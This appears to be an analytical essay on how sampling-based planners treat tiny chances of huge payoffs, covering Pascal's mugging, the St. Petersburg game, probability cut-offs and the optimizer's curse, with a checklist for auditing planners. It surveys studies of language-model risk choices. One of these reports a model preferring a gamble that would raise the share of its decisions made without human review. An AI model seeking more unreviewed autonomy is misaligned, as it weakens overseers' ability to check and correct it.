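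When impressions are plentiful, small errors matter only if the gamble and the safe alternative are almost equally good. The agent's expected loss in these near-ties is proportional to the average of

Σ p² ÷ (π × k²),

where π is the share of impressions a state receives and k is how finely the scale measures that state's payoff. If k were the same everywhere, the best π would equal p and there would be no oversampling. But the best scale is fine for common payoffs and coarse for extreme ones. In a near-tie, an extreme payoff is more likely to belong to an improbable state, because an extreme payoff in a probable state would usually settle the choice. The agent therefore measures improbable states less precisely and compensates by sampling them more often.

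In this result, the agent gives rare states extra attention before it knows their payoffs, whereas utility-weighted sampling gives extra attention to large differences, whether rare or common. Netzer and colleagues also assume bounded payoffs and many impressions, so they don't address a planner that takes ten draws and misses a state altogether.

Oversampling need not distort an agent's choices, because an agent that keeps the states separate can estimate each payoff and weight it by its true probability. But if the agent groups states together, it weights the payoffs within each group by how often it sampled each state. For example, someone who thinks of luggage only as "damaged" or "undamaged" will pay more for insurance after an advertisement that dwells on total loss.

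### Unbounded utilities

Utility-weighted sampling can turn the products p × |Δ| into probabilities only if their total is finite. In the St. Petersburg game, every prize's probability times its utility is 1, so the planner would have to draw infinitely many prizes equally often, which is impossible. If the game stops after 100 tosses, the formula works, and a planner that simulates one game favours paying a price of 20 about 87% of the time.

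A finite promise causes no such breakdown, but it can take up nearly all the simulations. If the mugger's promise grows while its probability stays the same, the share of simulations in which he pays approaches 100%. Almost no simulations are left for any ordinary danger in the same decision, such as a second robber round the corner.

Lieder and colleagues divide utilities by the range of possible outcomes to keep the numbers manageable, then add noise. For the long shot, the prize becomes 1 and the price 0.000005. The noise fitted to the gambles with stated odds has a standard deviation of 0.17, much larger than the scaled price, so a simulated loss looks like a gain about half the time.

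The noise may also undo the oversampling, because noise in either direction makes a difference close to zero look larger in absolute size. Lieder and colleagues argue, in a similar example, that it has no systematic effect on the simulation frequencies. If noise of this size enters the formula for q, the share of long-shot simulations that draw the win falls from 95% to below 1%, and the planner buys about half the time by chance. In Lieder and colleagues' simulations, customers buy a $2 Powerball ticket worth about $1 in 49.7% of cases. Choosing at random would give nearly the same rate, though Lieder and colleagues attribute it to oversampling the jackpot.

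### How the sampler finds the extremes

A planner that already knew every outcome's probability and utility difference wouldn't need to sample, so utility-weighted sampling is useful only if the planner has a way to favor extreme outcomes that takes less computation than working out all those values. Lieder and colleagues propose that memory provides one. In their learning model, each experience strengthens the memory of an outcome in proportion to how far the payoff was from what the person expected. Recalling outcomes according to the strength of their memories then approximates the formula for q.

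This moves the truncation from deliberation to experience. People can't recall an outcome they have never met, and someone who has watched 1,000 draws of the long-shot ticket has a 90% chance of never having seen a win. There is therefore still an effective threshold, but it depends on the number of past experiences instead of the sample budget. Forgetting raises it further. In one fit, a memory loses 37.5% of its strength each time the person chooses the same option again, so ten more choices reduce it to under 1% of its original strength.

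Engineers face the same obstacle when a program learns q from its own earlier samples. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* notes that rare failures may supply too few examples to learn from. The planner in Luo and colleagues' tiger game did better with importance sampling, but its model already included the dangerous state.

A planner can also simulate extreme outcomes because other people describe them. Pascal has never seen magic produce a reward, so if he drew his simulations from memory, none would include the mugger's reward. If he instead accepts the mugger's description, including the size of the prize, but keeps his own estimate of the odds, 99% of his simulations include the reward.

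## Checking whether stated probabilities bypass the sampling

A planner that draws outcomes in proportion to their probabilities refuses the mugger because the reward never turns up in its sample. But this works only if the planner samples whether the mugger delivers the reward. If it scores simulated outcomes with a number that already includes the reward's probability times its payoff, the reward affects the score of every sample.

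Suppose the planner simulates buying the long-shot ticket but not the draw that decides whether it wins. It scores the purchase at

0.0001 × 1,000,000 − 5 = 95.

Every run returns 95, so a planner with one sample buys the ticket, and more samples would not change its decision. At a price of 200, every run returns −100, and the planner always refuses. On this offer, it is maximising expected utility.

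More generally, let S be whatever the planner simulates and let the score be the expected utility given S. The average score is still correct, because E[E(u | S)] = E(u). The variance of the utility splits into two parts:

Var(u) = Var[E(u | S)] + E[Var(u | S)].

Only the first part can make a sample misleading, because the score already averages over the second. Statisticians call this method conditional Monte Carlo and use it to reduce noise. It improves most estimates, but it also removes the planner's accidental protection from the mugger.

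A planner can also bypass sampling for only part of the uncertainty. Suppose a seller charges 5 for a ticket with a 1 in 10,000 chance of paying 100 million, and the planner thinks there is a 1% chance that the seller is honest. The ticket is worth 100 in expectation. If the planner simulates both the seller's honesty and the draw, it buys only when its samples include a one-in-a-million win, which happens in 0.01% of runs with 100 samples. If it simulates only the honesty and values an honest seller's ticket at 10,000, it buys in 63% of runs. The effective threshold then applies only to the 1% chance of honesty.

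### Four routes and how to detect them

The simplest way for an agent to bypass sampling is to use odds stated by a seller or mugger. To check for this, an observer can offer the same ticket as a simulator that the agent has to run, without stating the odds. An agent that relied on the stated odds will then buy about 1% of the time instead of always if it can simulate only 100 plays.

A *learned value estimate* can have the same effect even when no odds are stated. Many planning programs stop a simulation early and score the position with a trained estimator. If the training minimises squared error, the estimate approaches the mean payoff, which for the ticket is 95 after the price. If it minimises absolute error, the estimate approaches the median, which is −5. A score near 95 from a single run points to a mean estimate, because a finished simulation of the ticket can only return −5 or 999,995.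 The training data may also leave out the rare outcome, since 1,000 plays probably include no win.

A language model can calculate the expectation in its written reasoning. Averaging several such calculations does little to limit the effect of one high guess if the model guesses the odds afresh each time. Nine guesses of 1 in 10 quadrillion and one of 1 in a trillion average to about 1 in 10 trillion, a thousand times the usual guess. Reading the reasoning helps to detect such a calculation, but it doesn't always reveal how the model reached its answer. Raising the ticket's price from 99 to 101 is a better test, because a model that calculates correctly will switch from buying to refusing.

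In the last route, the planner decides how many outcomes to sample based on the claimed stakes. It adds draws until the payoff is likely to appear, rather than putting the payoff into every sample. An observer can detect this by raising the promised payoff at fixed odds and recording how many draws the planner takes.

The table shows how often different agents would buy. The estimator in the third row uses the average of its training plays, and the planner in the last row takes one draw for every 100 units of the advertised prize.

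| Agent | Original ticket at 5 | Original ticket at 200 | 1 in 10 million chance of 1 billion, at 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 plain draws | 1% | 1% | 0.001% |
| Stated odds or a correct calculation | Always | Never | Always |
| Estimator trained on 1,000 plays | 9.5% of estimators, every time | 9.5% of estimators, every time | 0.01% of estimators, every time |
| Budget set by the prize | 63% | 8%, with ties in another 18% | 63% |

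### Why the mugging takes this route

No one has a simulator that produces working magic at the right frequency, so the mugger's reward can affect the decision only if Pascal attaches a probability to its description. As Kaczmarek notes, in Bostrom's version Pascal first states how likely the mugger is to keep his promise, independently of what he promises. The mugger then only has to choose a large enough reward. With Bostrom's numbers, every run returns 100 − 1 = 99, so a planner with one sample hands over its wallet. Doubling the promise raises the score to 199, so the planner is as vulnerable to larger promises as any other expected-utility maximiser with unbounded utility.

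### Giving less credence to larger claims

Pascal could refuse to name a figure until he has heard the promise. The economist Robin Hanson suggested why Pascal's credence should then fall as the promise grows. If a vast number of people exist, very few of them can decide the fate of all the rest. The chance that Pascal is one of those few should therefore shrink in proportion to the number of people at stake. This is usually called the *leverage penalty*.

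Suppose the mugger promises to help N people, each worth one unit, and Pascal's credence is 0.001/N. The offer is then worth

(0.001 ÷ N) × N = 0.001,

whatever N is, and Pascal keeps a wallet worth 1. A weaker penalty fails. With a credence of 0.001/√N, the offer is worth 0.001 × √N, and Pascal pays once N passes a million.

Yudkowsky later objected that an agent with such a severe penalty could hardly ever believe a true claim of this kind. Let N be 10^100, and suppose the mugger does something a trillion times more likely if he is genuine. Pascal's credence rises from 10^−103 to 10^−91, so he remains practically certain that the mugger is lying. But the offer's expected value is now a billion, so he pays anyway, as he would in this example after any evidence that favours the mugger by a factor of more than 1,000. The penalty also depends on counting people. Bostrom's mugger promises extra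 days to Pascal alone, so Hanson's argument would have to count days of life instead, which is harder to justify.

Another reply is that someone might equally well reward Pascal for keeping his wallet. A reader's comment on "Most* small probabilities aren't pascalian", an essay about everyday precautions against remote risks, proposes ignoring the offer if the same reasoning supports the opposite action equally well. But this works only if the two possibilities cancel almost exactly. If Pascal thinks the opposite reward is just 1% less likely than the mugger's, the original promise still leaves a net expected gain of 1 util, which equals the value of the wallet. Doubling the promise is then enough to make him pay.

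### Distrusting weakly supported estimates

Another comment on the same essay draws on an argument by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. On this view, the mugger's odds are more or less made up and could be wrong by many orders of magnitude, so a Bayesian should shrink the offer's estimated value towards what such offers are usually worth.

In the simplest model, the values of offers follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If someone estimates an offer's value at X, with a normally distributed error of standard deviation s, the adjusted value is

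X ÷ (1 + s²).

An estimate of 1,000 shrinks to about 0.001 if its error is 1,000, but only to 500 if its error is 1. Good evidence can therefore still persuade the agent, while a larger unsupported claim can raise its estimate less than a smaller one.

This works only if the error grows fast enough with the claim. If s stays at 1,000, an estimate of a billion is still worth about 1,000 after the adjustment. The result also depends heavily on the normal distribution, which treats enormous values as almost impossible from the start. If the *logarithm* of the value is normally distributed instead, centred on a value of 1, with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude and an estimation error of three, a claim of 10^20 shrinks to a median of 100. But a claim of 10^40 shrinks only to 10,000, so a mugger can again succeed by promising more.

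Without a sceptical prior, uncertainty can make an offer look better, because expected utility depends on the mean, which uncertainty can raise far above the median. One reader of the essay mentions multiplying five rough guesses, each uncertain by an order of magnitude. If each error is lognormal with a standard deviation of a factor of ten, the product's mean is about 570,000 times its median.

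The essay accepts the intuition about weak evidence but recommends building it into the probability and then taking the result at face value. A planner following this advice would correct the probability before using it as a score.

### Applying a discounting rule after all

A designer could add an explicit rule for ignoring small probabilities, but it has to be applied before probabilities are multiplied by payoffs. If all 100 scores are 95 after that step, trimming the highest and lowest 3% still leaves an average of 95. The rule can use stated odds and written calculations because they list probabilities and payoffs separately. A learned estimate of 95 could describe either a gamble or a sure gain, so the estimator would have to output a whole distribution, and its training data would have to include the rare outcomes.

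A cut-off of 1 in 1,000, applied in the right place, makes the planner refuse the ticket every time, rather than 99% of the time as with 100 draws. But the planner then also has the rule's weaknesses, including its sensitivity to offers just above the cut-off.

A probability cut-off would also exclude small chances that rest on good evidence. *Most\* small probabilities aren't pascalian* puts the chance of an engine failure on a typical flight at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. Pilots plan for one before every take-off, but under Buffon's cut-off they would not. The essay also cites an estimate that one vote has a probability between 1/n and 10/n of deciding an election among n voters, so a cut-off of one in a million would exclude that chance in any election with more than ten million voters.

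Kaczmarek proposes ignoring outlandish outcomes instead of improbable ones. In his first version, an outcome's distance is how much an agent would have to change its picture of the world if the outcome occurred. The agent averages this distance over the theories it takes seriously and ignores outcomes whose average is above a cut-off. In his counterexample to this version, two theories each have a credence of 49%, and each makes a different event normal and the other's event very distant. A third theory, with a credence of 2%, makes a third event normal, while the first two place that event at a moderate distance. The average distances are about 102 for the first two events and 98 for the third. With a cut-off of 100, the agent ignores the first two events and may treat the third as certain.

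Under his revised rule, an outcome is outlandish only if it occurs solely under theories that together have very little credence. The agent must consider snow in Los Angeles, which fits ordinary theories of the weather, but may ignore interdimensional magic. A mugger who starts with an ordinary promise would eventually have to claim something outlandish, because ordinary theories limit what one person can deliver. The rule still needs a cut-off, now for the credence in theories. A planner would also need to know which theory each outcome depends on, and neither a sampled payoff nor an expected value contains that information.

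### What language models do with stated odds

Language models often receive gambles as text that states the odds, so they could easily bypass the sampling. Researchers have measured very little about how models respond to tiny chances of vast payoffs, but several recent studies show when models calculate.

*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) asked models to choose between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a sure amount from 5 to 15 tokens, 50 times for each amount. GPT-4.1 was indifferent at about 7.6 tokens, GPT-5.1 at 9.3 and GPT-5.6 at 9.5. The study counts the last two as risk-neutral because the sure amounts rose in whole tokens. Older models came closer to the expected value of 10 tokens when they saw all the sure amounts together or reasoned before answering, both of which make calculation easier.

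Some of the written answers contain the expected-value calculation, but the models don't always act on it. In a scenario about how many of every 100 decisions an AI system may make without human review, Gemini 3.8 Flash computed 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 10 = 45 and preferred the gamble to a sure 34. Claude Opus 5 also computed 45 for the same gamble but chose a sure 14 instead, arguing that autonomy was the wrong thing to maximise. Larger sums also made the leading models more cautious. As the gamble's expected value rose from $10 to $10 million, the discount Claude Sonnet 5 applied grew from about 10% to 24%. All these gambles had even odds, and Mikaelson and colleagues say that very unlikely extreme payoffs still need study.

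The closest test of tiny odds uses the St. Petersburg game. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, asked 28 models for the most they would pay to play. The models could answer only with a number, and extended reasoning was mostly switched off. In the main runs, 26 models gave finite bids, with a median of $10. In another version, the game stopped after 20 tosses and paid $1,048,576 if the coin had not landed heads by then. The expected value of this version is exactly $21, and 26 of the 28 models were classified as matching it, though that category also includes infinite bids.

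A bid of $21 gives full weight to a 1 in 524,288 chance of winning over a million dollars. A planner with 100 draws would typically value the shortened game at about $9, as would an agent that ignores chances below 1 in 1,000. Most of the models therefore seem to have bypassed sampling even without writing out a calculation. But they didn't consistently maximise expected value. The original game always pays at least as much as the shortened one, yet at least 11 models bid less for it. Even when told to work out the original game's expected value first, 23 of the 28 models gave finite bids. Huang and colleagues had also excluded models that couldn't calculate this value, so their sample favours models that can.

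Removing stated odds affects some models much more than others. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) tested 20 models on three pairs of gambles, presented either with stated odds or as histories of 20 or 100 past payoffs. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, both trained for reasoning, stayed close to maximising expected payoff in both formats. Conversational models such as GPT-4.1, and most of the smaller open models trained for reasoning, moved much further from it when they saw histories. The rarest outcome had a probability of 10%, which 20 draws miss only 12% of the time, so the study provides little evidence about truncation.

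When older models learned only from feedback, they often acted as if they ignored rare events. In one task in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash chose 100 times between nothing and a gamble with a 90% chance of gaining 1 and a 10% chance of losing 10. The gamble loses 0.1 on average, but the models took it in 74% to 90% of rounds, depending on the model and how it received the history, and people took it in 71%. The models mostly picked whichever option had paid more in the previous round, much as a planner would if it sampled only one outcome. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) reports more mixed results from a card game, where some models favoured a deck with rare penalties and others a deck with smaller, more frequent ones.

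*Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) included a choice between a 0.1% chance of $5,000 and a sure $5 in its tests of models from 2023 and 2024. Both options are worth $5 on average, so a model that calculates expected value has no reason to prefer either, and the question can't show that stated probabilities bypass the sampling.

A mugger also needs the model to act on its own credence. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked models 16 differently worded questions about each of 500 cases in each of three areas, including medical screening. A single inferred degree of belief predicted both the stated probabilities and the bets of the most capable models well, but those of weaker models much less well.

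In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) asked small open models for a probability before mentioning any payoffs, then asked again with the payoffs included. The models changed their stated probabilities although the evidence was the same, and they sometimes made choices inconsistent with the new probabilities. Asking about a mugger in these two steps would show whether a model's credence in the promise falls as the promised payoff grows. In the published tests, though, acting was never worthwhile at a probability below 9%.

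## Judging whether the truncation protects the agent

When nobody states the odds and the planner has to sample the payoff itself, missing rare outcomes does protect it. With 100 draws, it refuses the long-shot ticket 99% of the time, and it would give Bostrom's mugger its wallet about once in 100 trillion encounters. This takes no upper bound on utility, no theory of how credence should fall as promises grow and no contested axiom. (The planner's majority choices can still form a circle, which the axioms of expected utility forbid.)

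The refusals also usually leave the planner better off. In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, Monton argues that people who maximise expected utility in the St. Petersburg game or Pascal's mugging will probably end up poor and close to death for no good reason. Rethink Priorities gives a milder case, a choice between a sure 990 and a gamble with a 1 in 1,000 chance of paying 1 million that otherwise loses 10. The gamble is worth 990.01 on average, so an expected-utility maximiser takes it for the extra 0.01 and ends up 1,000 worse off 99.9% of the time. A planner with 100 draws takes the sure 990 in about 90% of runs.

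### Budget, repetition and the number of options

The planner is safe only while its samples contain no win, and each draw is another chance to sample one. If it takes n draws for each of m separately sampled options and receives r such offers, the chance of at least one sampled win is

1 − (1 − p)^(n × m × r).

| Situation | Total draws | Long-shot ticket (1 in 10,000) | Bostrom's mugger (1 in 10 quadrillion) |
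| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One offer, 100 draws | 100 | 1% | 1 in 100 trillion |
| One offer, 10,000 draws | 10,000 | 63% | 1 in a trillion |
| 70 offers, 100 fresh draws each | 7,000 | 50% | 1 in 1.4 trillion |
| 1,000 offers, 100 fresh draws each | 100,000 | 99.995% | 1 in 100 billion |
| 1,000 tickets at once, 100 separate draws each | 100,000 | 99.995% | 1 in 100 billion |

The protection against the mugger passes all of these tests easily, but the protection against the ticket passes only the first. If a designer doubles the planner's number of draws seven times, from 100 to 12,800, its majority choice changes from refusing the ticket to buying it, even though its goals and simulator stay the same.

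Over 1,000 offers with 100 fresh draws each, the planner buys about ten tickets and pays about 50 in total. The chance that any of the ten wins is 0.1%. They are still good purchases by expected utility, since each ticket is worth 100 on average. But if a seller cut the prize to 600, each ticket would be worth only 0.06. The planner would buy just as often, because one sampled win would still raise its estimated average to 6. A fixed-threshold agent with a cut-off above 1 in 10,000 would refuse all 1,000 offers.

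Pruss raises the opposite worry about such an agent. If it lives forever and regularly turns down the same small chance of a gigantic benefit, it almost surely misses an infinite amount of value. The planner does a little better because its choices vary. It accepts 1% of offers, so it wins about once in a million, compared with once in 10,000 for an agent that always accepts.

Truncation does more damage when the list of options is long. Suppose the planner can take a sure 500 or buy a ticket for 5. With one ticket on offer, it takes the 500 in 99% of runs. With 1,000 tickets, each sampled separately, at least one sample almost certainly contains a win. That ticket then looks worth 10,000, so the planner buys it. An expected-utility maximiser would take the 500, because the ticket's true value after the price is 95. The planner therefore gives up 405 on average, and it wins nothing 99.99%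 of the time.

Taking more draws helps only slowly. With 10,000 draws per ticket, the planner still buys one about 45% of the time, because six wins in any one ticket's sample are enough to make it buy. With 100,000 draws per ticket, it practically never does. Using the same 100 draws for every ticket solves the problem if the tickets all win on the same number, but not if each wins on a different one.

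People can make the same mistake. At the University of Warwick, 64 undergraduates sampled freely from sets of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 gambles and chose one gamble from each set to play for money. In larger sets, they took more samples in total but fewer per gamble. They reliably favoured gambles with high sample averages. As the sets grew, the gambles they chose had higher sample averages but not higher true expected values. In the two largest sets, students who followed the sample averages fairly closely won nothing 56% of the time, compared with 50% for random choices. So people who seem to neglect rare events when choosing between two gambles can end up seeking them when choosing among 32.

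### The optimizer's curse

The decision analysts Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, describe the general problem. Even if every estimate is unbiased, an agent that picks the option with the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed. The reason is that

E[highest estimate] ≥ highest true value ≥ E[true value of the option picked].

The first inequality holds because the estimate for the truly best option is right on average, and the highest estimate is never below it.

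Smith and Winkler simulated choices among three options whose estimates have a standard deviation of 1. *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) fixes an error in the results and gives larger figures. If the three options are equally good, the chosen one falls short of its estimate by 0.85 on average. If their true values are 1 apart, the average shortfall is 0.54, not the 0.22 first published, and the agent picks the best option 73% of the time. If they are 3 apart, the average shortfall is 0.07.

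The optimizer's curse gets worse with more options. With 30 equally good options, the chosen one falls short of its estimate by about two standard deviations, according to the introductory essay *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. With 1,000 options and normally distributed errors, the shortfall would be a little over three. For the planner choosing among 1,000 tickets, it is about ten: the estimate for one ticket has a standard deviation of about 1,000, and the ticket it buys looks better than it is by 9,900. The shortfall is larger for long shots because nearly all the error in their estimates comes from a few samples that are far too high.

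Smith and Winkler recommend Bayesian shrinkage, the same kind of adjustment that Karnofsky applies to weakly supported estimates. Firms that run many online experiments have the same problem when they keep the version that tested best. Mudd (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, reports that an adjustment of this kind reduced the bias more than existing methods did, including in tests at Meta. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, find that leaving the estimates alone works best when the options differ a lot, and that other methods work better when the options are similar.

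If the planner knows that its 1,000 tickets are alike, it can pool their samples. With about ten wins in 100,000 draws, it values every ticket at roughly 100 and takes the sure 500. But if the alternative is to keep its money, it now buys a ticket nearly every time, because pooling makes its estimates accurate, which removes the curse but also means the planner no longer ignores long shots.

### Missed disasters

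A small sample can miss rare disasters as easily as rare jackpots. Suppose a job pays 5 but carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing 1,000,000, so its expected value is −95. A planner with 100 draws takes the job 99% of the time. Over 1,000 such offers, it accepts about 990 and has a 9% chance of at least one disaster.

Adding options makes the planner more likely to chase a rare jackpot and also more likely to run into a rare disaster. At 10,000 draws, the planner refuses a single job of this kind 63% of the time. But if it can choose among 1,000 equally dangerous jobs and samples each one separately, about 370 look safe, and it takes one of those. To have an even chance of refusing them all, it would need about 73,000 draws per job, ten times as many as for a single job.

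An explicit rule can treat the best and worst outcomes differently. Beckstead and Thomas note that someone who only wants to avoid pursuing tiny chances of huge gains can apply tail discounting to the best outcomes alone. They also think neglecting terrible outcomes is harder to justify than neglecting wonderful ones. A planner that samples outcomes in proportion to their probabilities can't make this distinction. A designer could make it oversample only disasters, but the difference in treatment would then be a deliberate choice, as it is with an explicit rule.

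### Reckless, timid or non-transitive

Beckstead and Thomas's trilemma applies to every theory of how good prospects are, so a planner's choices must also fit somewhere in it if "better" means "chosen more often". Beckstead and Thomas define the three possibilities roughly as follows:

- *Reckless*: for any sure payoff and any probability above zero, however tiny, there is some finite payoff so large that the tiny chance of it is better.
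- *Timid*: there are cases where even a slight fall in the probability of a payoff is so bad that no finite increase in its size can make up for it, however strictly one defines "slight".
- *Non-transitive*: A is better than B and B is better than C, but A is not better than C.

In one example, a dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the years by ten and cuts the probability by 0.1%. After 50,000 swaps, the ticket is for 10^50,000 years but has less than a 1 in 10^21 chance of working, and the person dies that night. Refusing one of the swaps seems timid, and preferring the last ticket to the first seems reckless. If every swap is an improvement and the last ticket is still no better than the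 first, "better" is non-transitive.

Suppose a planner values each year equally and takes fresh shared draws for every comparison. Each ticket works if the same random number falls below that ticket's probability. When the new ticket succeeds at least once in the sample, it almost always has the higher average, because its prize is ten times as large. Samples in which only the old ticket succeeds are about a thousand times rarer than these, and in all other samples the two tie. The majority choice is therefore to accept every swap. But when the planner compares a late ticket with the original sure year, it takes the year whenever its sample contains no success.

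| Draws | First ticket that usually loses to the original year |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | after 693 swaps |
| 100 | after 4,973 swaps |
| 10,000 | after 9,573 swaps |
| about 4 sextillion | none of the 50,000 |

For any fixed number of draws, this planner's preferences are non-transitive if the devil can make enough swaps. With 100 draws and a ticket that has been through 10,000 swaps, it would prefer its original year to the ticket in 99.5% of samples. Using a hundred times as many draws only delays this reversal by about 4,600 swaps. But if the number of draws keeps growing, the planner eventually becomes reckless, accepting any tiny chance of a large enough payoff.

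A planner that uses the same sample for every choice has consistent preferences, but it is timid. It swaps until the ticket's probability falls below the lowest random number in its sample, and it won't go further, whatever the payoff. Tail discounting has a similar feature, which Beckstead and Thomas call *threshold timidity*. Improving 10^80 lives with a probability just below the threshold is no better than improving one life with a probability just above it. The planner's threshold is equally sharp but differs from sample to sample.

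*In Defence of Moderation* (Barrett, 2024) defends a limited kind of timidity. On this view, the devil's argument resembles the puzzle in which removing one grain never turns a heap of sand into something else. The boundary between negligible and non-negligible probabilities is vague, so no single swap seems to cross it, but enough swaps do. The planner's boundary is blurred too, because the chance of sampling an outcome falls gradually with its probability. But this doesn't make the planner's majority choices transitive, and its boundary, unlike Barrett's, moves when a faster computer lets it draw more samples.

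The planner has one advantage over tail discounting. In an example adapted from Barrett, a charity would save 1,000 lives for certain, while a research project has a 1 in 10^18 chance of creating 10^27 happy lives. Tail discounting favours the charity. But if there is already an independent 1% chance that those 10^27 lives will exist anyway, tail discounting favours the research, because an outcome that good is no longer improbable. With 100 shared draws, the planner picks the charity in both cases, because both options have the same background and it cancels out. Barrett's preferred rule, *difference-making discounting*, is designed to remove the background, since it applies tail discounting only to the difference an option makes. With separate draws the background doesn't cancel, and chance differences between the samples lead the planner to pick the research about 35% of the time.

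### Where a threshold comes from

Someone could accept all this and still object that a sample budget is an arbitrary basis for an attitude to risk, because stopping a simulation after 100 draws doesn't give an agent a reason to ignore a danger.

Explicit rules have a similar problem. Monton's answer is that each person can work backwards from their own judgements about cases. According to Rethink Priorities, he would pay $50 to play the St. Petersburg game, and he derives his threshold of about 1 in 2 quadrillion from that price. But the threshold also depends on the assumed rule. A sampling planner whose median valuation of the game is $50 takes about 190 trillion draws, so its effective threshold is about 1 in 270 trillion, roughly eight times higher than Monton's.

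Lundgren and Stefánsson review several other proposals, drawing on work by the philosopher Martin Peterson. One is to ignore any risk below a specific probability, but this faces Bernoulli's old problem with 1/100 and 1/99. A second is to ignore any risk whose effects nobody could later detect. But whether anyone can detect an extra 0.5% risk of death depends on how many people were already dying of the same cause, and that number doesn't make the extra risk any less serious. A third is to ignore artificial risks no greater than natural ones of the same type, but some natural risks, such as radon, are well worth avoiding.

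Peterson prefers a vague limit and thinks nobody doubts that a lifetime risk of 1 in a trillion is negligible. Lundgren and Stefánsson reply that this depends on how many people bear the risk. In a population of 10^20, a risk that small would kill about 100 million people. Aven and Seif defend thresholds for negligible risks as useful in practice, and Stefánsson and Lundgren answer them in *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?* (2022).

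A sampling budget is easier to defend as principled if it is based on the cost of computing. Lundgren and Stefánsson cite Mumpower's point that ignoring tiny risks can give the same result as a full cost-benefit analysis if tiny risks are sufficiently more expensive to eliminate than larger ones. Similarly, an outcome that is ten times rarer takes ten times as much computing to find by sampling. A planner that stops when further draws are no longer worthwhile therefore has a reason for its threshold, and should lower it when computing becomes cheaper.

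The effort of sampling justifies stopping the search, but it doesn't show that the missed outcomes are unimportant. If someone reliably told the planner about a 1 in 10,000 danger, that effort would no longer be a reason to ignore it. Nor does limiting the samples for this reason give lasting protection from improbable outcomes. The best number of samples rises as computing gets cheaper, and if it also rises with the stakes, a mugger can push it up by promising more.

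The epistemic defence of rounding down bases the threshold on the coarseness of the evidence, which Rethink Priorities compares to a microscope's limited resolution. This makes the threshold less arbitrary, but Rethink Priorities concedes that someone still has to decide how poor the evidence must be before rounding down is allowed.

A sample of 100 draws also can't reliably distinguish a chance of zero from a chance of 1%. But the planner can usually improve this by running its simulator again, whereas people often can't get better evidence about a remote possibility. The planner also misses outcomes regardless of how good the evidence for them is. It is as likely to miss a casino jackpot with exactly known odds as an outcome whose probability is wildly guessed to be the same.

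The epistemic defence applies more naturally to the simulator. If someone built it from 1,000 observations, an event that never occurred in them could still have a probability of about 0.3%. Running the simulator a million times would measure its frequencies precisely without making them more accurate. The quality of the data can therefore be a non-arbitrary reason to stop drawing, but not a reason to assume that an unobserved disaster is impossible. Here, Rethink Priorities suggests choosing a higher probability within the plausible range when underestimating the danger would be worse than overestimating it. A plain sample average doesn't allow for that adjustment.

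### A checklist for a given planner

1. Check whether the payoff has to turn up in a sample. If the planner scores options with stated odds or a learned value, sampling may not protect it at all.
2. Count the draws over the planner's whole period of use, not just for one decision. Suppose it takes 100 draws per option and receives 20 offers a day for a year, each in ten separately sampled versions. That makes 7.3 million draws, so it has an even chance of sampling a win at odds of about 1 in 10 million. The chance that it ever samples the mugger's reward is still below one in a billion.
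3. Divide the largest prize by the number of draws per option. If the result is well above the value of the best safe alternative, a single sampled win will usually decide the choice.
4. Find out who writes the list of options. A seller who can add tickets or repeat offers can wear down the protection without improving the odds. Keeping one sample stops repeated offers from working, but a win or a disaster missing from that sample stays missing.
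5. List the disasters the planner must not overlook and their probabilities. For a 95% chance of sampling one with probability p, it needs about 3/p draws on that option in that decision, or 30,000 for a 1 in 10,000 danger. If it can choose among many options with similar dangers, it needs more.
6. Find out what sets the budget. If it depends on hardware, repeat these checks after every upgrade. If it depends on the claimed stakes, test whether a larger promise at the same odds makes the planner draw more.
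7. Ask whether the designer would choose the resulting threshold on purpose. If not, an explicit rule for jackpots and a separate search for disasters would be easier to defend than a default number of draws.
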